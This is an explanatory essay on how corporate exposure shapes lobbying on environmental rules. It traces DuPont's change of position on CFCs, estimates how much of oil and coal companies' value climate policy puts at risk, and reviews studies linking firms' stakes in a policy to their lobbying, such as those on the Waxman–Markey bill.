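The argument over timing continued. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site. In October 1991 the company moved its own deadline up to 1996, citing new findings on ozone loss (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*). It had also planned to have its main refrigerant substitute in commercial production by the end of 1990, so an early deadline would cost it less than before. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable in 1991.

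### Why an expensive substitute was attractive

The leading substitutes were close chemical relatives of CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still contain chlorine, but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, though they warm the climate. One of these, HFC-134a, was DuPont's main hope for refrigerators and car air conditioners.

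Price estimates for CFC substitutes varied widely. According to a July 1987 trade magazine quoted in a court transcript on McSpotlight, *Day 011* (1994), substitutes would cost up to three times as much as CFC-11. Gannes reported an estimate of three to five times for HFC-134a, and Maxwell and Briscoe give five to ten times for the new substitutes in general. HCFC-22, which was already on sale, cost at most 50% more but suited fewer uses.

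The substitutes' high prices were part of their appeal to producers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a producer sells 100 tonnes of a CFC at $1,000 a tonne and keeps 5% as profit, earning $5,000. If the substitute sells for $5,000 a tonne and the producer keeps 15%, it earns $30,000 on only 40 tonnes, before the cost of a new plant. DuPont had a similar plan. It expected to sell smaller quantities of several specialised chemicals, at higher prices and with fewer competitors. This could work only if governments took CFCs off the market everywhere, since customers who could still import them would have no reason to pay for the substitutes.

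Customers would bear most of the extra cost, and there were reasons to think they would accept it. Gannes cites the alliance's figures that American companies spent $750 million a year on CFCs to produce goods and services worth $27 billion, so CFCs made up less than 3% of the final value. Food packagers switched to HCFC-22 in 1988 and expected their customers to notice no difference in price. But if companies had bought the same quantities of CFCs at five times the price, they would have paid another $3 billion, or 11% of the value of their output, and some industries faced particular difficulties. Makers of foam insulation had low margins and price-sensitive customers. General Motors estimated that redesigning its car air conditioners for HCFC-22 would cost more than $600 million. Refrigeration companies worried most about equipment already in use, which might become useless if supplies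 of CFCs ran out.

In 1994, Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell called the CFC case a Stiglerian situation, after the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. This closely resembles Wilson's client politics, with CFC users paying. The public also gained from the CFC rules, which made possible what Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

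Large producers gained most of the benefits to industry. Making a CFC took one chemical step, but making HFC-134a took at least two and perhaps four. Every candidate substitute also had to pass years of toxicity tests. In early 1987 DuPont thought it had found an excellent solvent for the electronics industry, 132b, but researchers then discovered that it made male rats sterile. Thirteen producers pooled their toxicity testing, but each still had to develop its own manufacturing process. DuPont spent $10 million on substitutes in 1987, over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any rival by Falkner's account. New factories would cost hundreds of millions more. A small producer could make an unpatented CFC cheaply, but it could not easily afford to develop substitutes and build factories for them.

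Producers could also profit from CFCs themselves during the phase-out. When a government limits output and demand stays high, prices rise even if production costs stay the same. The EPA projected that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion from the protocol and the resulting shortages. That is more than nine years of American CFC sales at 1988 prices, and it looks high given Fortune's forecast that prices could double over a decade. If prices doubled steadily over ten years while sales volumes fell steadily by half, the extra revenue from the American market would be about $2.5 billion. The EPA may have expected a steeper price rise, or counted more years or foreign sales.

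Congress took part of this gain through a tax on CFCs, which it passed in the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the tax to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, but those became law only in November of that year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Du Pont Does 'The Right Thing' For the Ozone* had already referred in March 1990 to tax legislation passed the year before.

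The substitutes were also a less certain source of profit than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to washing circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to processes that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for a new solvent. DuPont thus lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Petroferm, a small Florida company, made a solvent from citrus peel and tested it with AT&T. Other users found ways to need less refrigerant or none. But DuPont based its 1986 and 1988 decisions on the profits it expected, and it could not have known how much of the market would disappear.

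### What changed in 1986?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported limits because it expected to make more money from substitutes than from CFCs. This explains why the company could accept a phase-out, but not why it waited until 1986. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had been poor earners since the late 1970s, and DuPont had identified possible replacements by then. Patents do not explain the timing either. Mostafa Tolba, then head of UNEP, said that industry supported the protocol because CFCs were no longer under patent. But General Motors chemist Thomas Midgley had developed them by 1930, so the basic patents must have expired decades earlier. DuPont officials also denied that patents had influenced the decision.

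Haas (1992), in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, gives more weight to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who persuaded the American government and DuPont to act and so changed the choices open to everyone else. The discovery of the ozone hole and a review by DuPont's scientists both came shortly before the company's reversal. Yet its September 1986 statement does not suggest that new evidence had convinced it. In the statement, DuPont maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger and that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over the previous 20 years. The company had argued in the early 1980s that governments should wait because the science was uncertain, but it now argued that they should limit emissions because the uncertainty might last for decades. The only new fact it offered was that production was growing again, which others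 had been saying for years.

The threat of a domestic rule fits the timing better. By the spring of 1986, environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts, and EPA officials were saying that only an 85% reduction would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. Steed and the alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. The Montreal Protocol was weaker than the domestic rules they feared, and it would also bind European producers.

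This could have changed DuPont's position even if it expected to lose money under a treaty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its CFC business is worth 100 with no new rule, 40 under a strict rule in the United States alone, and 90 under a worldwide limit that allows time to develop substitutes. If the company opposes everything and the chance of an American rule is 10%, its business has an expected value of 94, so it does better to resist. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected value falls to 70, and the company should support the treaty. It does better to support the treaty once the chance exceeds one in six. This assumes that DuPont's support would secure the treaty and prevent the stricter domestic rule. The example shows how a company can change its position even when the cost of each rule stays the same.

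Profit, science and regulation were closely connected. The ozone hole made a strict rule more likely, and the possibility of selling substitutes made a worldwide rule tolerable. Of the three, the prospect of a domestic rule changed most between 1982 and 1986, and it best explains when DuPont changed its position. Expected profits better explain why DuPont did so before its European competitors, which still had their aerosol customers and so had more to lose from a cut in production.

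In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, three weeks after its chairman had refused to do so. The Ozone Trends Panel reported in between, while CFCs' share of DuPont's sales and the likely cost of substitutes can hardly have changed. This timing suggests that science influenced the decision, but it doesn't rule out financial motives. A DuPont official later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. That may well be true, since the company had already considered them in 1986. The panel's findings also made a tighter treaty more likely, as DuPont's managers understood.

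DuPont also had to consider its reputation, because it had many other products to defend. Its vice-president for external affairs wanted the company to announce first and get most of the public credit. Multinational Monitor (1991) called DuPont the largest corporate polluter in the United States, based on the 348 million pounds of pollutants it reported discharging in 1989.

DuPont's CFC business was only 2% of the company, but its sales of more than half a billion dollars a year were worth defending, which helps explain the twelve years of resistance. The defence was also cheap by comparison, at least in the early years, when the whole industry's research programme cost no more than $5 million. The Freon division had most of the expertise on CFCs and much of the contact with officials, and its managers had more at stake than DuPont's shareholders because CFCs were most of their job. The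 product's small share of the company probably made it easier for senior management to give it up once a rule was coming, but gave nobody much reason to volunteer beforehand.

### DuPont's other regulated products

Lead additives for petrol were also a small share of DuPont's business, but when the EPA issued rules in 1973 to reduce the lead in petrol by stages, the company sued. So did the Ethyl Corporation, which depended on the additives for far more of its business. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1976. Refiners could replace lead largely by changing how they made petrol, so DuPont could not expect to sell them a more profitable substitute. It therefore had less to gain from the lead rules than it later expected to gain from limits on CFCs.

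DuPont's response to limits on HCFCs was much like its early defence of CFCs. It had planned to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs. In 1990 it told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready, and argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, and by 1991 DuPont accepted controls on the most damaging ones while still defending others. ICI had invested mainly in HFCs and did not add HCFC capacity. Falkner connects this difference to a reversal in the negotiations. The United States had led the campaign against CFCs, but in the early 1990s European governments other than France pushed for an earlier end to some of the transitional chemicals. DuPont and ICI were both large, diversified companies, so the share of their value at risk cannot explain much of this, and the kind of plant each had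 chosen to build is a better explanation.

HFCs later became a target of regulation because they warm the climate. By 2013 DuPont supported a proposal by the United States, Canada and Mexico to limit them under the Montreal Protocol. In *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, a presentation for the company, McFarland called the scientific case compelling and said that business was comfortable with the protocol. He also listed DuPont's replacements, including a car refrigerant with 99.7% less warming effect than HFC-134a. This time DuPont had a substitute available when it took its position, and it did not repeat its twelve years of resistance.

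While DuPont was giving up CFCs, it owned Conoco, which had been the ninth-largest oil company and second-largest coal producer in the United States when DuPont bought it, according to The Pop History Dig. Oil and coal were a much larger part of DuPont than CFCs had ever been, and it had no substitute for them that promised higher profits. Linden names DuPont as a founding member of the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed climate legislation. This fits the idea that greater exposure leads to opposition, but only loosely, because DuPont seems to have left the coalition while it still owned at least part of Conoco. Rome (2019), in *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism*, notes that DuPont belonged only briefly, before Charles Holliday became chief executive in 1998, and DuPont did not finish selling Conoco until 1999.

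## How much of an oil or coal company's value depends on reserves?

CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's sales. ExxonMobil, the largest private oil company, earned about three quarters of its 2024 profit from producing oil and gas ($25.4 billion of $33.7 billion). Peabody, the largest American coal producer, sells almost nothing but coal. But a climate rule would rarely stop production at once, and the oil a company sells in the next few years is worth much more to its shareholders than the oil it would sell decades from now. The share of value at risk is therefore usually smaller than the share of profit.

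### From the ground to the share price

Proved reserves are oil, gas or coal that a company can extract profitably with reasonable certainty under present conditions. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, makes oil companies report them every year using average prices over the previous twelve months, so the total rises and falls with the price. After the low prices of 2016, ExxonMobil removed about 3.5 billion barrels at Kearl, a Canadian oil sands mine, from its proved reserves, although the oil was still there and the mine was still running.

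A company records its reserves on the balance sheet at what it spent to acquire and develop them, less a charge for what it has already extracted. It must write them down if it no longer expects to recover that amount. A field it found cheaply decades ago can lose most of its market value without any write-down, so write-downs are a poor measure of exposure. American rules require a separate estimate of what the proved reserves will earn after costs and taxes, discounted at 10% a year. Investors do a similar calculation with their own forecasts, add the value of the company's other businesses and any oil they expect it to find, and subtract its debts.

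At a discount rate of 10%, $1 received in twenty years is worth 15 cents today. Suppose a company's reserves will earn $1 billion a year for 20 years. Their present value is $8.5 billion, and $6.1 billion of that, or 72%, comes from the first ten years. A rule that strands the reserves due to be sold in the last ten years would therefore remove about 28% of their value. At a discount rate of 5%, it would remove 38%. If the reserves make up three quarters of the company's value and have no other use, the rule would remove 0.75 × 0.28, or 21%, of the company's value at the 10% rate. That is about ten times the share DuPont would have lost by scrapping all its CFC plants with nothing to replace them.

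The rule could also change the price of the oil the company still sells. Suppose a barrel sells for $70 and costs $40 to produce. If the rule reduces demand and the price falls to $60, the company makes a third less profit on every barrel it sells in the first ten years, and the reserves lose 52% of their value instead of 28%. If the rule instead restricts supply and the price rises to $80, the extra profit in those ten years makes up for nearly all the stranded barrels, and the loss is only 4%. CFC producers stood to gain from shortages in the same way.

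Oil companies can gain a lot from a shortage. *Stranded Assets, Princely Profits* (Semieniuk, 2026) describes how the world began 2026 with too much oil and prices well below $70 a barrel. War in the Middle East then cut supply, crude often sold for more than $100, and oil companies made very large profits for the second time in five years. In the five years to September, energy shares returned 22.5% a year, against 17.6% for technology shares.

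A limit on drilling in one place has little effect on the world price, so the local producer bears the loss and its rivals elsewhere make the sales. In 2018 Colorado voted on a proposal to keep new wells at least 2,500 feet from homes. Oil and gas companies spent about $40 million opposing it, and voters rejected it. DuPont had similarly feared a CFC rule that applied only in the United States.

Proved reserves account for only part of an oil company's share price. ExxonMobil had proved reserves of about 20 billion barrels of oil equivalent at the end of 2024, enough to last about 13 years at that year's rate of production. If investors expected level profits forever and discounted them at 10%, the first 13 years would supply 71% of the company's value. The other 29% would depend on oil and gas that the company had not yet added to its proved reserves. In *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition*,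 an economic model published in 2026, a permanent climate policy lowers the value of fuel in the ground, and companies respond by exploring less as well as extracting less.

### Which assets have another use?

Reserves are about as specific as an asset can be. Some oil goes into plastics and other products that aren't burned, but not nearly enough to replace the market for fuel. Specificity is therefore close to 1 under a worldwide rule, though it may be lower under a national rule, since the company might still be able to export.

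A refinery can sometimes make something else, at a cost. Phillips 66 converted its refinery at Rodeo in California to make fuel from vegetable oils and waste fats. The plant could once process about 120,000 barrels of crude a day, and it now produces about 50,000 barrels of renewable fuel a day. Some pipelines could carry hydrogen or carbon dioxide after modification, but only if a customer at the other end wants the gas. Drilling crews and geologists can work on geothermal wells or on storing carbon dioxide underground. Trading desks are probably the least specific part of an oil company, because oil and gas traders can also trade electricity or metals, and they need little equipment.

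Oil companies have made limited use of these possibilities. TPI Centre's *Oil and gas companies set to increase production and ignore climate commitments* (2026) covers 16 oil and gas companies and six diversified miners. The oil and gas companies most often moved into new business through low-carbon fuels and renewable electricity, but none of the companies assessed had plans on the scale needed for net-zero emissions by 2050. Part of the reason is that wind and solar power have usually earned oil companies less than oil, whereas DuPont hoped to earn more from CFC substitutes than from CFCs. Skills and equipment that could move to another industry do little to reduce a company's resistance if the new work pays much less.

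### How much fuel would have to stay in the ground?

*The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming* (McGlade and Ekins, 2015) gives the best-known estimate of how much of the world's reserves would go unused if warming were kept below 2 °C. Burning all the reserves would release about 2,900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. For at least an even chance of staying below 2 °C, emissions from 2011 to 2050 had to be limited to about 1,100 billion tonnes. McGlade and Ekins modelled the world's energy system and found that the cheapest way to stay within 2 °C left 33% of oil reserves, 49% of gas and 82% of coal unused before 2050.

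These figures assume that power stations and factories can capture and bury some of their carbon dioxide from 2025. Without carbon capture, the unused shares rise only slightly, to 35%, 52% and 88%, because the model treats the technology as expensive and slow to spread. Location makes a much bigger difference. The United States would leave 6% of its oil and 92% of its coal unused, while Canada would leave 74% of its oil, most of it in oil sands. The same temperature target therefore gives American coal producers much more reason to worry than American oil producers.

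Welsby, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Unextractable fossil fuels in a 1.5°C world*, repeated the exercise for a stricter limit and estimated that nearly 60% of oil and gas and 90% of coal would have to stay in the ground until 2050. *“Bad” Oil, “Worse” Oil, and Carbon Misallocation* (2026) projects that a path to net-zero emissions would strand reserves very unequally across oil-producing countries.

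More recent estimates look worse, partly because the world has kept emitting. According to Oil Change International's *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026), oil, gas and coal projects already under way would emit nearly seven times the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C. That budget gives a one-in-two chance of staying within the limit, as Beer (2026) explains in *Existing Fossil Projects Put 1.5°C Far Out of Reach*. Without carbon capture, about 85% of the carbon in those projects would have to stay in the ground to stay within that budget. Oil Change International campaigns for a fossil fuel phase-out and means the figure as a warning, but an investor could conclude from it that governments will miss the target and the reserves will keep their value.

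These percentages don't measure the share of company value at risk. McGlade and Ekins counted probable reserves as well as proved ones, and a company will usually extract its proved reserves first. The unused barrels also tend to be the expensive or distant ones, which contribute least to present value. Holder's *Keep it in the ground* reports an estimate by the think tank Carbon Tracker that listed companies hold three times as much fossil fuel as the world could burn while limiting warming to 1.5 °C, but this does not imply that their shares would lose two thirds of their value.

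### Who would bear the financial loss?

Mercure and colleagues (2018), in *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil fuel assets*, estimated a worldwide loss of $1 trillion to $4 trillion from stranded oil, gas and coal. For the highest figure, they assumed that investors expected demand to follow International Energy Agency projections, but that governments then adopted policies with a 75% chance of keeping warming below 2 °C, and countries with cheap oil pumped faster to sell it while they could. In that case, owners would lose about $12 trillion by 2035, worth $4 trillion after discounting at 10%. Some loss would occur even without new climate policies because electric cars and solar power were already reducing future demand, so lobbying against those policies could not prevent that part.

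In a later study of oil and gas alone, Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022) put the loss at $1.4 trillion. They compared profits over 15 years, discounted at 6%, in a world heading for 3.5 °C of warming and in one where the European Union and East Asia carried out their net-zero pledges. They then traced the ownership of more than 43,000 oil and gas assets. Companies listed on stock markets would record $1.0 trillion of the loss. But many companies have other companies, funds or governments as shareholders. When the loss is traced through these shareholders to the final owners, governments would bear 34% of it and private individuals more than half.

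The United States and Russia would each have about $300 billion of stranded oil and gas assets, while Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Iran would have less than $50 billion each. Their losses would be small even though the Middle East held over half of the world's unburnable oil in McGlade and Ekins's model. Much of that oil would not have been sold for decades anyway, so it adds little to a 15-year calculation. Gulf producers also have such low costs that they would still make money at lower prices, and they would take customers from Canada and the United States.

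A longer horizon changes the result. *Financial markets are betting on failure of the Paris Agreement*, a 2026 preprint, compares the value of the world's proved oil reserves at futures-market prices with their value at the lower prices of a net-zero scenario. The difference is $20.8 trillion at a discount rate of 3% and $10.3 trillion at 7%, and six countries account for 76% of it. The calculation assumes that producers still extract all the oil, over 55 years, so the loss comes from lower prices rather than from oil left in the ground. The difference is therefore a poor estimate of physical stranding, but a reasonable guide to how much governments with very large reserves could lose.

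The discount rate affects states more than companies because states own oil that will last longer. If profits are equal in each of 55 years, the second half of the barrels supplies 7% of present value at a 10% discount rate and 31% at 3%. A government that expects to depend on oil for two more generations therefore has good reason to care about losing the oil from the 2060s, a loss that a private investor might hardly notice. The preprint also compares the net-zero oil price for 2030, $42 a barrel, with the prices that 13 exporting countries need to balance their budgets. Only Qatar and the United Arab Emirates could balance theirs at that price.

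Governments can respond by selling sooner or by obstructing climate policy. IEP Bocconi's *The Starting Gun on Stranded Assets* interprets the United Arab Emirates' withdrawal from a decades-old system for managing oil supply as the possible start of a race to sell. But the immediate trigger was the war with Iran, and high prices alone are enough reason to pump more. Colgan, Green and Hale write that Saudi Arabia has tried to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5 °C target because it depends on oil exports.

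Many private shareholders have much less to lose than the companies they own. Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues estimate that the richest 10% of American households would bear about 82% of American losses, but that they would lose only 0.4% of their wealth. These households hold diversified portfolios, while oil company managers and workers mostly rely on one job. Lost wages and payments to suppliers would be about four times the lost profits. If oil companies acted only for their shareholders, they might fight climate rules less hard than the companies' own exposure suggests.

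### Coal companies with little else to sell

Coal has the largest share of unburnable reserves, but Semieniuk notes that it earns far less profit than oil and gas. Coal producers therefore tend to have a lot at stake for their size and less money to defend it. Many have also had heavy debts. In 2011, near the top of the market, Peabody bought the Australian miner Macarthur Coal for about $5 billion, while Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources bought rivals for $3.4 billion and $7.1 billion. All three were counting on strong demand for steelmaking coal. Prices fell instead, and cheap gas from fracking took customers from coal-fired power stations. Alpha went bankrupt in August 2015, Arch in January 2016 and Peabody in April 2016.

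During the same years, coal producers fought the Clean Power Plan, which the EPA proposed in June 2014. The plan aimed to cut carbon dioxide emissions from American power stations by 32% from their 2005 level by 2030. Murray Energy, a private coal company, sued within weeks, but a court dismissed the case because the EPA had not yet finished the rule. Peabody hired the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe, who argued that the plan was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, and it never took effect.

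The plan can't have been the main cause of the bankruptcies, since nobody ever had to comply with it. Expectations of regulation may have made lenders more cautious, but cheap gas and the debts from 2011 were the main causes. Murray Energy's later history supports this. In 2017 its chief executive, Robert Murray, gave the Trump administration a list of rules he wanted removed. The administration acted on much of it, but the company still went bankrupt in October 2019. Coal's share of American electricity had fallen from about half in 2005 to less than a quarter in 2019.

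A company in financial trouble can have reason to fight a rule that is not its biggest problem, because its margins are already thin. If a mine earned $5 a tonne and falling prices have taken $4 of that, a rule that costs another $1 eliminates the remaining profit. But when a company owes more than it is worth, the benefit of defeating a rule goes to its lenders first. Shareholders then have little reason to pay for the campaign, though managers may still hope to save their jobs. At Murray Energy, the chief executive was also the main owner.

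Diversified mining companies could leave coal more easily. Rio Tinto sold its last coal mines in 2018 and kept its iron ore, copper and aluminium. Anglo American turned its South African coal mines into a separate company, Thungela, in 2021. The mines stayed open under owners that had fewer other products to sell and may defend the mines harder. Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues call the shift of threatened assets to new owners "ownership leakage".

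### Reserves that companies call safe

In 2014 ExxonMobil told its shareholders it was confident that none of its reserves were or would become stranded. Shell said much the same about its proved reserves that year. Yet Colgan and colleagues reported that both were among the five oil companies that later spent heavily on climate lobbying.

The two positions can be reconciled. ExxonMobil was confident largely because it forecast that the world would keep needing oil and that governments were very unlikely to adopt the strictest limits. It did not claim that such limits would be harmless. Suppose a strict policy would cost a company $100 billion and has a 5% chance of passing. The company can honestly tell investors that it expects to sell all its oil, but its expected loss from the policy is still $5 billion. Lobbying that lowers the chance to 4% is worth $1 billion to the company and also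 makes its forecast more likely to come true.

Proved reserves also leave out much of what a company owns or hopes to own. A company with only 13 years of proved reserves could sell every barrel and still lose the value that investors had assigned to later discoveries. It may also have refineries to protect. In 2018 Washington State voted on a carbon fee that would have started at $15 a tonne, or roughly $6 for a barrel of oil. BP, which said it supported carbon pricing, gave about $13 million to the campaign against the fee, objecting that it exempted some large polluters. One state's fee could hardly have affected the value of BP's oil fields, but BP owned the largest refinery in Washington.

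Companies also have reasons to be optimistic in public, since admitting that reserves are at risk could lower their share price and raise their borrowing costs. Loughborough University's *UK oil and gas firms face hidden risks in net zero transition* describes a study based on company reports and 22 interviews with industry insiders. The study concluded that many British companies underestimated the risk and might have overvalued their assets, and that smaller companies with ageing North Sea fields were especially vulnerable. Such optimism is not necessarily deceptive, however. New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2018, accusing it of misleading investors about the likely cost of climate rules, and lost the case in 2019.

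### Write-downs and new investment

The largest write-downs came in 2020, when the pandemic caused oil prices to collapse. BP, Shell and ExxonMobil each wrote off well over $10 billion. Most of this reflected lower expected prices, and it is hard to separate the effect of climate policy from that of the pandemic. Total, the French oil company, was unusually explicit about stranded assets. It looked for fields with high costs and more than 20 years of reserves, which it might not finish producing by 2050, and identified two Canadian oil sands projects as stranded. It wrote down its oil sands by about $7 billion. In 2023 it sold its stakes in both projects to other oil companies, which continued to produce from them.

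Several recent write-downs by oil companies have been on low-carbon businesses. Shell took a charge of about $1 billion on an American offshore wind project at the start of 2025. In January 2026 BP said it expected write-downs of $4 billion to $5 billion, mainly on its low-carbon investments. BP had promised in 2020 to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030, but in February 2025 it abandoned what remained of that goal. It also raised planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and cut planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion. The TPI Centre found in June 2026 that major oil and gas companies were planning to increase production.

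These changes probably increase the companies' exposure to future climate rules, because a company that spends more on oil fields and gives up its wind farms has more to lose from the rules and less to gain. DuPont could restart its neglected research on CFC substitutes at a modest cost, but an oil company would need to replace most of its business.

The table compares these firms. The entries on specificity are judgements, and they assume a rule that applies worldwide.

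| Firm and threatened asset | Share of the firm's value | Specificity | Available substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont: CFC plants | About 2%, judging by sales | High for the plants, lower for the chemical expertise | HCFCs and HFCs, which it expected to be more profitable |
| Private oil major: oil and gas reserves | About three quarters at ExxonMobil, judging by profit | Close to 1 for reserves, lower for refineries and pipelines, lowest for trading | Biofuels and renewable power, usually less profitable |
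| Gulf state oil company: oil and gas reserves | Nearly all of the company, and much of the state's income | Close to 1, though low costs allow profitable sales for longer | Few within the company; the state may have other investments |
| Single-business coal producer: coal reserves | Nearly all | Close to 1 for power-station coal | Steelmaking coal, if the firm has suitable mines |
| Diversified miner: coal reserves | Usually a minority | Close to 1 for the coal | Copper and other metals that a low-carbon economy needs |

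## Do firms with more at stake lobby harder against regulation?

DuPont, ExxonMobil and Peabody roughly fit the idea that a company fights harder when it has more to lose, but three companies cannot establish a pattern. Researchers have therefore compared hundreds or thousands of firms, and they find fairly consistently that firms with more at stake in a policy are more likely to lobby over it. But many of those firms want the policy to pass, and hardly any of the research measures what share of a firm's value is at stake.

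### Specific assets and requests for protection

When Alt and colleagues published their Norwegian study in 1999, nobody had yet shown directly that firms with specific assets behave as the theory predicts. The study linked specific assets to contact with the government. However, one of its two indicators of specificity, research spending, is imperfect because research-intensive firms may contact officials for other reasons, such as applying for grants.

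Egerod and Justesen (2022), in *Asset Specificity, Corporate Protection and Trade Policy*, studied a different outcome, petitions for antidumping duties, which are tariffs on foreign companies that sell a product for less abroad than at home. Governments set these duties product by product, and sometimes company by company, so a firm can win protection for itself alone. They also measured specificity differently, as the share of a firm's assets that are fixed, such as land, buildings and equipment. Their main sample has 1,030 observations of petitioning firms in 19 jurisdictions.

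Firms with a larger share of fixed assets were more likely to win, but the difference was small. The average success rate was 84%, according to the study's online appendix. Among firms seeking protection for the same product, a fixed-asset share one standard deviation (19 percentage points) higher raised the chance of success by about two percentage points. It was also associated with a duty about 8% larger (47% of the price instead of 44%). The result for duties is less certain, and it changed sign when Egerod and Justesen used the fewest controls.

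Every firm in the sample had already asked for protection, so the study is about who received it, not who lobbied for it. Only about a fifth of petitioning firms had complete financial data. Fixed assets are also not necessarily specific, since many tenants could use an office tower in a city centre. A half-tested drug is not a fixed asset, but it may be worth little to anyone except its developer. A software company with a large research budget would have highly specific assets by the Norwegian measure and hardly any by this one. The two studies' similar results are mildly encouraging because their measures are so different, but neither study involved a rule that threatened the firms' assets.

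### What lobbying reports leave out

Most studies of climate lobbying rely on reports that companies and lobbyists must file under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Filers must report the total spent during the quarter, the issues and bills discussed, and the agencies or houses of Congress contacted. They don't have to disclose which side the company took or how it divided the money among issues.

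*Climate Exposure Drives Firm Political Behavior* (Baehr, Bare and Heddesheimer, 2023 draft) gives the example of a General Motors lobbying report from early 2020. The company spent $3.24 million that quarter, and the topics it listed included tax credits for electric vehicles and a bill to repeal fuel economy standards. The list doesn't show whether General Motors wanted the repeal.

Researchers fill these gaps with assumptions, which can change the totals a great deal. Suppose a company spends $1 million on lobbying and lists five issues, one of them climate. Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016), in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, would count the whole $1 million as climate lobbying. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, would count $200,000.

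These reports omit a good deal of political spending. They cover only the federal government, and Leippold and colleagues found that only 19 states publish meaningful figures of their own. The $40 million that oil and gas companies spent against Colorado's drilling proposal in 2018 would not appear in the federal reports, because it went into a state ballot campaign. Trade associations file their own reports, but not every member may share their position. PG&E, the California utility, openly supported limits on carbon emissions while it belonged to the US Chamber of Commerce, which fought them, and it left the Chamber in 2009 for that reason.

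### Betting on the Waxman–Markey bill

One way to tell whether a firm should support or oppose a policy is to look at how investors expect the policy to affect it. The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, usually called the Waxman–Markey bill after its sponsors, made this possible. It would have capped greenhouse gas emissions starting in 2012 and lowered the cap every year, to 17% below the 2005 level in 2020 and 83% below it in 2050. Firms would have needed a permit for each ton they emitted and could have traded permits, a system called cap and trade. The House of Representatives passed the bill in June 2009, but the Senate dropped its own version in July 2010.

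Since the bill never became law, nobody could observe what it cost. Meng (2014), in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, estimated the cost with an event study. The usual difficulty with event studies is deciding when investors first began to take a policy seriously. Meng avoided it by using a contract on Intrade, an online betting exchange, that paid out if the United States adopted cap and trade by the end of 2010. The price of the contract showed how likely bettors thought this was. In simplified form, Meng estimated

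unusual share price movement = γ × change in the bill's probability

where γ (gamma) is the fraction by which the bill would change the firm's value. If the probability rises from 40% to 50% and a firm's shares fall 0.3% more than market conditions would explain, the bill would cost the firm about 3% of its value.

Meng estimated that the bill would have reduced the total value of listed American firms by about $150 billion, or 1%. Two results suggest that investors were paying attention to the bill itself. Manufacturers just above the threshold for free emission permits did about 6% better than those just below it, and more carbon-intensive manufacturing industries lost more.

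However, only 143 people traded the Intrade contract, for a total of $190,000 over twenty months, and two of them did much of the trading. The estimate changed little when Meng left out the days those two were active. It is harder to explain why finance, information and real estate had large, statistically significant losses while the losses in mining and utilities were not significant. News that raised the climate bill's chances may also have raised those of other Democratic legislation, some of which would have mattered more to a bank than a price on carbon.

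Meng and Rode's *The Social Cost of Lobbying Over Climate Policy* (2019) combined estimates of this kind with lobbying records. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago institute where Rode worked, reports that the more a firm expected to gain or lose, the more it spent. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*. General Electric and PG&E, both among the largest spenders, stood to gain, while the expected losers included Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford.

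Meng's working paper has figures for 234 listed firms that lobbied. Among winners, 1% more spending on lobbying was associated with a gain about 0.36% larger. The corresponding figure for losers was 0.45%, which was not significantly different. Meng interpreted both figures as returns on lobbying, so a losing firm would reduce its loss by 0.45% if it spent 1% more. EPIC's claim is different. A firm may lobby because it expects a large loss, but its lobbying may also change the bill and make the loss smaller. Among winners, both effects would make spending and gains rise together. Among losers, they work in opposite directions, so the link between spending and expected losses could be stronger or weaker than it looks.

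Meng and Rode also estimated that the bill would have had a 55% chance of becoming law without lobbying, and that lobbying reduced this to 42%. They put the expected harm from that reduction at $60 billion, which is 13% of the $467 billion in climate damage that the bill would have prevented.

This estimate depends on their finding that the losers' spending had more effect per dollar than the winners'. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, reports that the two sides spent comparable sums, and EPIC reports that the winners spent more. If both sides' dollars had been equally effective, the lobbying would have roughly cancelled out or helped the bill. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that the losers may have been better at organising, at working out how the policy would affect them or at lobbying on related issues, but that they lacked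 the data to decide among these explanations.

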